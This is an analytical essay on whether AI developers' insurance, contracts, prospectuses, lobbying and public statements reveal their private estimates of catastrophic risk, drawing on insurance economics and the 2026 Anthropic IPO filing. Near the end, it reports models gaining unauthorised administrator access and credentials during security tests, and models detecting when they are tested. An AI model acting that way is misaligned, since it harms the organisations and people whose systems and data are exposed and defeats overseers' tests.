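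The available evidence suggests that insurers refuse AI cover more because they can't estimate the risk, and because many customers could have losses at once, than because they have concluded that AI is too dangerous. The Geneva Association found that generative AI clearly failed three of the nine traditional tests of whether a risk is insurable: the largest possible loss, the average loss, and how much the insurer knows compared with the customer. Munich Re is willing to insure systems it has tested, which suggests that better measurement can persuade insurers to offer cover. But AXA XL's refusal to cover users of outside services fits both explanations, because those users can't show the insurer how the model works and tend to rely on the same few models. A better test would be to give insurers equally good information about a popular model and an obscure one, and see whether they still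 limited cover for the popular one.

### Why a small limit doesn't mean low concern

A developer's cover is the smaller of the amount it wants and the amount insurers will sell. If insurers will sell no more than $300 million to any one developer, a developer that wants $300 million and one that wants $5 billion will end up with the same policy, even though their fears are very different.

A developer that fears larger losses could even buy less insurance. A $300 million policy would fully cover a developer whose largest imaginable loss is $250 million, but it would cover only 0.6% of a $50 billion loss. A developer that feared the larger loss might reasonably decide that the policy wasn't worth negotiating, and spend the premium on making its models safer.

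There is some evidence that OpenAI wanted more cover than it could get. The people who disputed the size of its policy agreed that it was inadequate, Kalinich said that insurers lacked the capacity for companies that build AI models, and OpenAI was discussing other ways to pay. If anything, this suggests that OpenAI took the lawsuits seriously. It doesn't show how likely OpenAI thought it was to lose them, or whether it was worried about anything else.

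The offers a developer turned down would be more informative than the policy it bought. If insurers had been willing to sell OpenAI $1 billion of cover at a rate of 5% and it had bought only $300 million, that would suggest it put the chance of such a large loss below 5%. OpenAI and its broker would know whether insurers made such an offer, but neither has publicly reported one.

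## Why contracts say little about catastrophe

A developer's insurance is a poor guide to how worried it is about ordinary lawsuits, partly because insurers sell so little cover, and an even poorer guide to how worried it is about catastrophe. A disaster big enough to bankrupt a developer would wipe out its owners' stake with or without a policy, so they have little financial reason to buy one, however likely they think the disaster is.

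### Losses larger than the company

A company that causes more harm than its assets can cover pays only what it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit, known as the judgment-proof problem, in a 1986 paper. A developer with $200 billion in assets would pay for all of a $50 billion disaster it caused. In a $1 trillion disaster it would pay $200 billion, and the victims would bear the other $800 billion.

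This affects what the developer will spend on safety. Suppose a $1 billion programme would cut the yearly chance of the trillion-dollar disaster from 1% to 0.7%. That saves society $3 billion a year on average but saves the developer only $600 million, so a developer that cares only about its own money won't pay for it. An outsider who assumed the developer would bear the full trillion-dollar loss would conclude from its refusal that it expected the programme to cut the chance by less than 0.1 percentage points, when it expected a cut of 0.3 points.

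*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence that companies behave this way when they risk damaging the environment, and that compulsory insurance can help. The possibility of bankruptcy also has a small effect in the other direction. If a company has a 5% chance of bankruptcy, $1 billion spent on safety costs its owners only $950 million on average, because if the company went bankrupt the money would have gone to victims anyway. This effect is negligible for very unlikely disasters.

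Trout also asked whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion claim, which is about the most that any company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Many start-ups probably couldn't, and Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Trout was using figures from mid-2025. Anthropic has since built up $131 billion in cash, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could now pay.

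An insurer could sell cover against human extinction for almost nothing, whether it put the chance at 0.1% or 50%, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

### Two developers and one policy

Suppose two developers each have $200 billion in assets and $50 billion in yearly revenue. One puts the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at 0.1%, the other at 5%. Each can buy a $300 million insurance policy. OpenAI's policy was reportedly no larger than that.

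The first developer expects the policy to pay out an average of $0.3 million a year. The second expects a catastrophe about once every 20 years, so it expects an average payout of $15 million a year. That is 50 times as much, but still less than three hours of revenue. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for about 6–10% of the limit, or $18–30 million a year for this policy. Both developers would turn it down at that price because it is more than they expect the policy to pay out.

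Even $15 million is too high a value for the policy, which is worth nothing to the second developer's owners. If the disaster happens, they lose everything with or without it, because the company goes bankrupt and the $300 million goes to the victims. Someone who learned that neither developer had bought the policy could not tell the two apart from that.

A much larger policy would distinguish between the two developers. If it fully covered the trillion-dollar loss, its expected payout to victims would be $1 billion a year on the first developer's estimate and $50 billion on the second's. But nobody sells such a policy. According to Trout, all American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of around $1.1 trillion, so one claim would use up nearly all of it. Trout expected that insurers would be unwilling to offer a single developer much more than $500 million in cover, even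 if the law required developers to buy it.

### "If they believed it, they would insure"

AI developers carry little insurance, but inferring from this that their executives don't mean what they say about extinction requires several assumptions that may not hold. The same inference is reasonable for many business risks. For example, a shipowner who predicted storms but left the fleet uninsured would be hard to take seriously.

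Inferring a developer's private risk estimates from its contracts assumes that a worried developer would expect to bear the loss itself. This is plausible because a company with $131 billion in cash has a lot to lose, and most disasters that worry it would presumably fall short of extinction. A $20 billion accident would hurt it badly but wouldn't bankrupt it. However, the law doesn't clearly settle how much of the damage a developer would have to pay for if, say, a terrorist used its model to make a weapon. I think the assumption is fair for disasters a developer could pay for, but fails for anything much larger.

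The argument also assumes that suitable cover exists. Trout considered it almost certain that developers' current policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which rules out many of the catastrophes people worry about. A determined company could still ask the government for help. One precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 partly because American electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants until they could get affordable cover. AI developers went ahead without anything similar, which is probably the best evidence the doubters have.

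However, an electricity company could go on burning coal while it waited, whereas an AI developer that waits may lose its market to a rival. If the rival's model is just as dangerous, waiting doesn't make anyone much safer. A developer could therefore carry on without insurance even if it was as frightened as the electricity companies.

Finally, the argument assumes that a company's insurance reflects its executives' beliefs. No policy could help with extinction, so a company whose chief executive put the chance of it at 10–25% would still insure only against losses such as lawsuits. The lack of a large policy is some evidence that a developer isn't expecting a loss of a few hundred million dollars, which it might have been able to insure, but it is almost no evidence about how likely the developer thinks extinction is.

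### Why a worried developer might carry on

Trout first thought the judgment-proof problem was the main reason developers might take too little care, but was surprised to conclude that other pressures probably matter more. Trout guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

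Competition is one of those pressures. Developers have good reason to fix a model's everyday mistakes, because doing so wins customers. Work to prevent a rare disaster wins few customers and takes researchers away from the next model. In a survey Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning experts thought safety research should have a higher priority. Rivals can also copy much of this research for free. If a $100 million project would save each of five developers $30 million, it is worth $150 million to the industry, but no single developer would pay for it.

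The developers share a reputation too. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania damaged the whole American nuclear industry, including companies that had run their plants well. A careless AI developer could similarly cause a public backlash that mostly harms its competitors. The developer may also expect the government to rescue the industry because it matters so much to the economy, although Trout points out that a backlash and a rescue are to some extent alternatives.

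Start-up founders also tend to be unusually optimistic. Trout suggests that the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. If so, a developer's lack of precautions could reflect a sincerely low private estimate, but outsiders could learn little from it about the actual risk. The other pressures could instead lead a developer with a high estimate to behave like one with a low estimate.

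*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) recommends compulsory insurance, which could benefit AIUC, the AI insurance company that employs Trout. Trout says that AIUC did not fund the research, which was complete before Trout joined the company.

### How insurers have priced other disasters

A catastrophe premium would be useful to outsiders only if insurers could estimate the risk reasonably well. Trout reviewed insurers' record on four kinds of disaster, and their record on nuclear power is the most encouraging.

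A 1981 study inferred insurers' accident estimates from nuclear insurance premiums, much as an outsider might with an AI policy. It found that insurers expected about one serious accident for every 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report from 1975 had estimated one every 20,000 years. A country with 100 reactors would have an accident about every four years at the insurers' rate and every 200 years at the report's. A 1992 study of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

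The insurers' estimate may partly reflect hindsight, because the 1981 study came out two years after Three Mile Island. The implied risk could also look too high if insurers added a large margin for uncertainty to the premiums. But even if the premiums were three times the expected payouts and the study ignored this, the implied risk would still be one in 1,200, far above the government's figure.

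Nuclear insurers have advantages that AI insurers lack. Their pool, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects every site it covers and adds surcharges for the riskier ones. Trout reports that the pool's risk ratings correlate with the safety regulator's findings. Reactors also change slowly, while an AI developer may release several new models during a one-year policy.

Terrorism insurance shows that a low price doesn't always mean insurers think a risk is small. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. The premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold, though the danger to the airport surely hadn't grown that much. Insurers had charged nothing extra because they hadn't thought about the risk. Many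 current policies don't mention AI, probably for the same reason.

Life insurers had models of epidemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19. But insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

Cyber insurers did better. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. Strict policy limits helped keep claims down, and insurers can profit without being able to tell careful customers from careless ones. Schwarcz and Wolff cite this record in criticizing AI insurance, and they expect premiums for AI developers to depend on crude measures such as company size.

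Trout concludes that insurers price a catastrophe fairly well, even with little data, once they have recognised that it could happen, but fail badly when they haven't. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. This would produce estimates before a disaster, but they would come from insurers rather than AI developers.

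### Making developers buy cover

Trout proposes requiring a few of the most advanced developers to insure against specified catastrophes, with limits of around $2 billion or more. The insurer couldn't exclude weapons of mass destruction or infrastructure failures and would need a strong credit rating. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar case for compulsory liability insurance, on the grounds that an insurer that has to pay claims has a strong incentive to get the price right.

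Because the purchase would be compulsory, it would reveal nothing about the developer's estimate of the risk, but the premium could still reflect the insurer's. At a rate of 8%, a $2 billion policy would cost $160 million a year, enough to justify hiring people to study the risk properly.

Trout would also ban developers from using their own captive insurers, since a captive would do little to restrain its parent. The ban makes sense for safety, but it would remove the one insurer whose price might come close to the developer's private estimate of the risk.

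### Whose estimate a price would show

Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell such large policies, so most proposals have someone else carry part of the risk. Each proposal would produce a different kind of price.

| Arrangement | Whose estimate the price would show |
|---|---|
| Mutual insurer owned by developers | The developers' collective view of each member |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors' |
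| Risk-priced government indemnity | A panel of experts', including some from developers |
| Nuclear-style backstop | Private insurers', for the first layer of losses only |

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, for the leading AI developers. The mutual would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. The nuclear industry set up a mutual of this kind after Three Mile Island. Its members must belong to an industry body that inspects their plants, and the inspections affect their premiums.

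Suppose a mutual insurer owned by AI developers charged one member $40 million and another $120 million for the same $2 billion of cover. The members would apparently consider the second developer three times as risky. This would be better evidence than an ordinary insurer's quote, because the members understand the technology and would have to pay for each other's disasters. The overall level of the premiums would be less informative. A mutual returns any surplus to its members, so overcharging everyone costs them little in the long run. The members might also prefer not to publish the figures.

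Catastrophe bonds would at least have a public price, which in Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil's AI Frontiers proposal is the yearly coupon the developer pays investors. Coupons on existing catastrophe bonds consist of the expected loss plus a multiple of it, historically about two to five. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and, because the risk is new, a higher multiple of four to six, which gives a coupon of 10–14%.

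An outsider could reverse the calculation and infer from a 12% coupon an expected loss of 4% if the multiple is two, or about 1.7% if it is six. That is a fairly narrow range by the standards of AI contracts, but it would reflect the views of investors, who know much less than developers do. For this reason, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) doubt in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the bonds would reveal much. Somebody would still have to carry out an expensive assessment of the risk before investors could price it.

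Reti and Weil suggest that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also stay away because they did not know how to estimate the risk, or because the bonds would probably lose money just as their technology shares were collapsing. A developer's decision to issue a bond voluntarily would be more informative. Unless the developer is very cautious or wants the publicity, paying 12% a year is worthwhile on average only if it thinks the disaster is at least 12% likely each year.

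The government indemnity that Trout proposed in 2024 comes closest to a way of asking developers directly for their risk estimates. The fee for each training run would depend on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted.

For instance, the survey might ask whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If 30% of respondents say yes, but respondents predicted 15% on average, then "yes" earns a bonus. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so a respondent's honest answer is the one most likely to be more common than predicted. This works only if respondents expect most others to be honest.

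Developers would have a reason to understate a risk that raised their fees. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answer when calculating that developer's fee, but a developer could then gain by exaggerating the risk to raise its rivals' fees. Trout would therefore make sure that most respondents were independent. The published fee would mainly reflect the independent respondents' views, and the developers' individual answers, which outsiders would most like to see, might stay confidential.

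American nuclear operators also paid the government for an indemnity, but the fee depended on the plant's maximum power output. A careful operator and a careless one with equally powerful plants paid the same fee, so nobody could learn anything about their safety from it.

The indemnity was part of the Price-Anderson system, which now divides the cost of a nuclear accident into three layers. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. In a $50 billion accident, private insurers would pay about 1%, the industry 26% and the government 73%. Only the insurers charge a premium in advance based on each plant's risk. Operators pay into the industry layer after an accident, so that layer has no premium from which to infer a risk estimate.

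*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes three layers for AI: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) would also copy the nuclear rule that victims can claim from only one company, which for AI would be the developer. That would make a premium easier to interpret, because one policyholder would carry the whole risk instead of developers, cloud companies and customers sharing it.

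Another option is to make the industry share any damages that a bankrupt developer can't pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that developers would then have reason to monitor each other and might form mutuals voluntarily. But nuclear operators, who had shared the cost of large accidents since 1975, did not create an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island.

### Pricing extinction

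Mutuals, catastrophe bonds and nuclear-style backstops couldn't put a meaningful price on extinction, because their prices depend on what they would pay out afterwards. Trout's proposed indemnity could, because developers would pay the fee in advance and the experts' estimates could include the risk of extinction. The cover would be worthless in that case, but the fee would work like a tax on dangerous training runs. Weil suggests instead charging developers extra for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If a model caused $100 million of damage, and a court found that the same carelessness had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the court could add $10 billion in punitive damages, which a large developer could pay. The price of insurance against ordinary accidents would then also reflect the risk of much larger ones. Trout doubts that judges and juries could estimate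 such chances consistently.

*Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, a post by So8res on the forum LessWrong, makes the more radical proposal that developers compensate people in advance for putting their lives at risk. One reader objected that there is no objective probability on which to base the payments. The same reader would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if already worth $50 million. The price people demanded would therefore depend on their wealth as well as on how dangerous they thought AI was.

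### What interest rates show

In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for beliefs about AI in long-term interest rates, which are set in a much larger market. They argued that people who expect either extinction or very rapid economic growth have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher rates. Someone who would normally lend at 2% after inflation would want about 7.4% if they thought there was a 5% chance of extinction each year. Long-term rates were far too low to reflect such expectations, so the economists concluded that investors weren't expecting transformative AI soon.

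Hope and fear about AI both push interest rates up, so a high rate doesn't show which one is behind it. Government borrowing and central banks affect rates too. Rates also reflect the beliefs of investors, not developers. *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, an essay on Robin Hanson's blog, draws a similar contrast between investors and people who worry loudly about AI. An AI executive who privately expected a catastrophe would not noticeably affect the rate, being one saver among billions.

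## Public statements and the prospectus compared with contracts

Contracts reveal little about what developers believe about catastrophe, so outsiders have to rely on developers' public statements. Those statements deserve more weight when the speaker would lose more if they were false.

### What a false statement costs

| Source | What a false statement can cost | What keeps the cost down |
|---|---|---|
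| Interview or social media post | Embarrassment | Nobody can check a stated probability |
| Policy paper or essay | Credibility with officials | The company can revise it |
| Testimony to Congress | Prosecution, if the speaker knowingly lied | It is hard to prove that someone didn't hold an opinion |
| Prospectus | Damages to investors, even for an honest mistake | Only investors' losses count |
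| Contract | The payment the developer promised | Caps, carve-outs and bankruptcy |

Developers sometimes repeat a public warning to investors, who can sue if it is false. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make such weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The prospectus statement makes it more likely that Amodei meant the original warning.

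A promise can also weaken as it becomes more expensive to keep. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei said the company would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*, 2026). But Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. The prospectus is probably a better guide to what Anthropic will do than Amodei's remark.

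### What leaders and staff have said

In a 2023 podcast interview, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. That is broader than extinction, but journalists often report the figure as the chance that AI destroys humanity. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Both descriptions are too vague to show whether his estimate had changed.

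Sam Altman of OpenAI appears never to have given a comparable figure. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In May 2023 both executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It didn't include a probability, so people with very different estimates could sign it.

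Employees have recently been blunter. On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two colleagues who were staying at Anthropic had publicly backed parts of his criticism. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

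If Marks is right, the people who set Anthropic's policy, whose beliefs are the ones that matter here, are more worried than its ordinary staff. But this is one employee's impression, and Anthropic has not published a staff survey that could confirm it.

Hubinger's and Amodei's figures are hard to compare because Hubinger set a deadline and Amodei didn't. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 1% a year would give different estimates if one considered the next ten years (about 10%) and the other considered the next 25 (about 22%).

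Some former employees have given higher figures. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites two of them. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, later put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, even though this might have cost him $2 million in shares, which suggests that he believes his warnings.

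Resignations are therefore better evidence of sincerity than interviews, but they come from people worried enough to leave. Those who stay may also be worried. Hubinger, whose estimate is above 10%, has stayed, and some worried researchers think they can do more good inside a company than outside it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools that could be used to slow the automated development of AI.

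### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Critics accuse AI developers of exaggerating the dangers of their products, and suggest several motives. Warnings of catastrophe can make a product sound more capable to business customers. They may draw attention away from present harms such as plagiarism. They could also lead to strict regulation that shuts out smaller competitors. The investor David Sacks has long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, makes almost the opposite complaint, that the company warns the public about self-improving AI while boasting to investors about its lead in developing it.

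Alexander argues that the accusations of exaggeration are false, partly because AI experts with no company to promote are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control at 10% or more. Amodei was also discussing the danger in 2013, before working in technology and before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

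The 2013 discussion is strong evidence that Amodei's worry is sincere, because there was nothing to sell at the time. It is much weaker evidence for the figure of 10% to 25%, which may have been a quick answer to an interviewer's question. A sincere warning can also be good for business. The State of AI, a news site, argues that for five years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with unusually little harm to its business, because doing so helped distinguish it from its rivals.

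That became less true as the share sale approached. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that Hubinger's post could complicate the sale, and Senator Elizabeth Warren later wrote to Amodei demanding more scrutiny of the risks. An executive interested only in advertising would presumably have wanted staff to be quieter that autumn. But the warnings did little visible harm, since the shares closed their first day 17% above the offering price.

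Developers also have reasons to sound calmer than they are. Alarming statements could frighten customers, invite regulation and help people who sue them. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti noted. For example, if someone used a model to cause a disaster, the victims' lawyers could quote an executive's 25% estimate to argue that the company knew about the danger and carried on. Because alarming statements can hurt the company, they are somewhat more believable than reassuring ones from the same executive.

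### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 contains 69,800 words of risk factors, about 30% of the filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared it with other technology companies' filings. Meta used 15,600 words and Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400. Hardly anyone thinks quantum computers could cause human extinction, so a company can evidently list many risks without making a product that dangerous.

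Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's IPO filing in September. Its story, carried by The Straits Times as *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), reports that Anthropic devoted about 80 of the draft's 261 main pages to risks and 48 to describing its business. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had used about 38 of 277 pages in its own filing for risk factors. AI is only one of SpaceX's businesses, so this difference doesn't show that it considers its models safer.

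In the sentence that drew most attention, Anthropic writes that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI, if developed or used without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It adds that the danger is greatest if people misuse or weaponise such systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

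Anthropic gives no probability in that sentence and doesn't say who inside the company is concerned or whether management shares the concern. The sentence would be true if a single junior employee had once expressed concern. By October the concern was also common knowledge, because Hubinger had already said something much stronger in public.

In a more informative passage, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, the model used a password it had found to take administrator control, collect more credentials and view someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

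Anthropic also warned that its models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. According to Nolan, it expects that its ability to measure alignment, or whether its models behave as their developers intend, "may decline". The models now do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a model that misbehaved could undermine the work meant to catch misbehavior.

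If Anthropic's measurements are becoming less reliable, its private risk estimate may be too. An outsider who obtained that estimate would still need to know how much the company knew when making it.

Journalists and Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus very differently. Mills called its risk factors the wildest ever to appear in a company's listing documents, and Reuters called the existential warning extraordinary. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" by mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and by treating keeping models under control as mostly an ordinary technical problem. On this reading, Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as it could.

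The two sides are using different comparisons. Anthropic's prospectus is alarming compared with other prospectuses but mild compared with what Amodei and Hubinger have said. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful for inferring private beliefs because it uses statements from people in the same company. It suggests that someone who read only the prospectus would underestimate how worried some of Anthropic's senior people are. The prospectus may be milder because lawyers edited it, or because management is less worried than its most outspoken staff.

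### Why companies warn about so much

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus contained a false statement about something important or left out something investors needed to know. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Their damages depend on how far the share price has fallen below what they paid or the offering price, whichever is lower.

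Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If a serious accident cut the price to $50, and investors showed that Anthropic had left out a warning it should have given, they could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in total. Anthropic could reduce this by showing that something else caused part of the fall. An extra paragraph of warning costs almost nothing to write, and if it had even a 0.1% chance of preventing that claim, it would be worth about $32 million.

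Nobody can successfully sue a company for warning about a risk that didn't happen, so lawyers keep adding warnings. Since 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors to add a short summary, partly to discourage long lists. Anthropic's filing has about six times that many pages of risk factors. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

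Warning investors about a risk doesn't fully protect a company from lawsuits. Levine (2026) notes in *Nobody Can Read the Prospectus* that companies sued for fraud sometimes point to a warning deep in an earlier report, but that this doesn't often work. American courts have also let investors sue companies that described a problem as a possibility when it had already happened. Such suits give companies a reason to disclose real incidents, and probably explain why Anthropic reported its models' break-ins instead of warning only that break-ins might occur.

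*AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* (Ervine, 2026) pointed out months before the filing that companies have almost no legal incentive to warn investors about extinction itself, because no investors would be left to sue. Anthropic's lawyers were probably thinking of earlier and smaller losses. If the government banned advanced models because it feared extinction, for example, the shares would collapse and investors could still sue.

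Almost any developer would have included some version of the existential warning if its staff had publicly said what Hubinger said, whatever its management believed. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the warning should hardly change an outsider's estimate of what management believes. It would be more informative if it was already in the confidential draft Anthropic filed in June, three months before Hubinger's post. Anyone can check this, because companies have to publish their confidential drafts.

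Research on the risk factors that companies disclose supports reading them closely. In 2014 John Campbell and colleagues found that American companies facing greater risks disclosed more risk factors, and wrote more about the types of risk they faced. Yang Bao and Anindya Datta found the same year that about two thirds of the types of risk companies disclosed had no significant effect on how risky investors thought the shares were. In 2016 Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu found that share prices reacted more strongly to more specific warnings, such as those that named places or gave amounts.

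All three studies used annual reports about ordinary business risks, and none could test a warning about extinction. But the last result gives outsiders a reason to put more weight on the four break-ins than on the sentence about existential risk. An investor who sued over a false count of break-ins could check Anthropic's records, but would find it nearly impossible to prove that nobody had ever raised such a concern.

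### Positions on who should pay

Developers also reveal something about their risk estimates when they lobby over their own liability, because a bill that exempts a developer from paying for disasters is worth more to a developer that expects to cause one.

In February 2026 an Illinois state senator, Bill Cunningham, introduced SB 3444. The bill would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability if a model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, even if it had helped someone make a nuclear or biological weapon. The protection would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it, and its head of state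 policy called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Fortune, 2026).

Supporting the bill doesn't show whether a developer is slightly or very worried about such disasters, so OpenAI isn't necessarily more worried than Anthropic. Suppose the bill would save a developer from a $10 billion claim, and lobbying for it costs $1 million a year and raises its chance of passing by 20 percentage points. If the developer puts the yearly chance of the claim at 0.1%, the bill would save it $10 million a year on average, which makes the lobbying worth $2 million a year. If it puts the chance at 5%, the bill would save it $500 million a year and the lobbying is worth $100 million. In both cases the lobbying is worth more than it costs, so the developer should support the bill.

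Anthropic's opposition is just as hard to interpret. If Anthropic expected the bill to fail anyway, it gave up almost nothing by opposing it and improved its reputation. If it thought the bill might pass, it was giving up valuable protection. A company would do that if it considered a disaster very unlikely, but also if it considered one quite likely and wanted its rivals to have a financial reason to be careful.

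OpenAI's support was still a change. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that OpenAI had previously focused on defending itself against restrictive bills. It may have become more worried about being sued for a disaster, or it may have decided a friendly bill was the best way to prevent a harsher one.

Anthropic's record is less consistent than its position in Illinois suggests. In October, its draft of a federal AI law leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was stronger than a competing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the draft put the company on the defensive. Overriding state law doesn't necessarily reduce a developer's liability, since a federal rule could be stricter,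 but one set of rules is usually cheaper to follow than fifty.

Two efforts in the US Senate could provide a better test. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties wanted to make the companies that build and use advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse. If a developer lobbied hard for liability it would have to pay itself, and its support could decide the vote, that would be evidence that it expected to be careful, because it would be risking its own money.

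### Contracts to forecast risk

The Intercept described Pentagon contracts for "risk forecasting", which are closer than any others to a purchase of a developer's private risk estimate. If a company delivered the forecasts, it had to write down what its next models might do and how likely that was.

But a company that sells a forecast for a fixed fee doesn't lose money when the forecast is wrong. It may also want to please the buyer, since a high estimate of what a model could do might help sell the model to the military, and a high estimate of its failure rate might lose the sale. A forecast sold on these terms is closer to a policy paper than to an indemnity, even though it is sold under a contract.

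The Pentagon could encourage honesty by making the fee depend on accuracy. Suppose it asks for the probability that a developer's next model will be able to break into a certain type of network without human help. It pays $1 million multiplied by one minus the squared error, where the outcome counts as 1 if the model can do it and 0 if it can't. A developer that believes the probability is 20% and reports that figure earns $840,000 on average. If it reports 5% instead, it earns $817,500 on average, which is $22,500 less. Overstating the risk would also reduce its average fee.

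Even this small penalty would make the answer better evidence than a statement in an interview. The penalty would work for forecasts of abilities that testers can check within a few months, but not for forecasts of extinction. It also wouldn't help if Heidy Khlaaf is right that developers aren't much good at this kind of forecasting, because the Pentagon would be paying for an answer that was honest but still a guess.

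Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon may show its priorities better than any forecast. It refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic is challenging this in court, with mixed results so far. It warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand more protection in their contracts.

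Anthropic lost business by refusing, so the refusal is stronger evidence of its views than a statement that risked nothing. It could reflect a risk estimate, that its models were too unreliable to control weapons, or a moral objection that would apply even to a perfectly reliable model. The refusal may also have won over some customers and employees, which would have offset some of the loss.

### Spending that assumes survival

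Anthropic has committed about $750 billion to computing, by Mills's count. A company could do that even if its chief executive thought there was up to a 25% chance of catastrophe, because much of the cost, like any return, would come only if the world survived.

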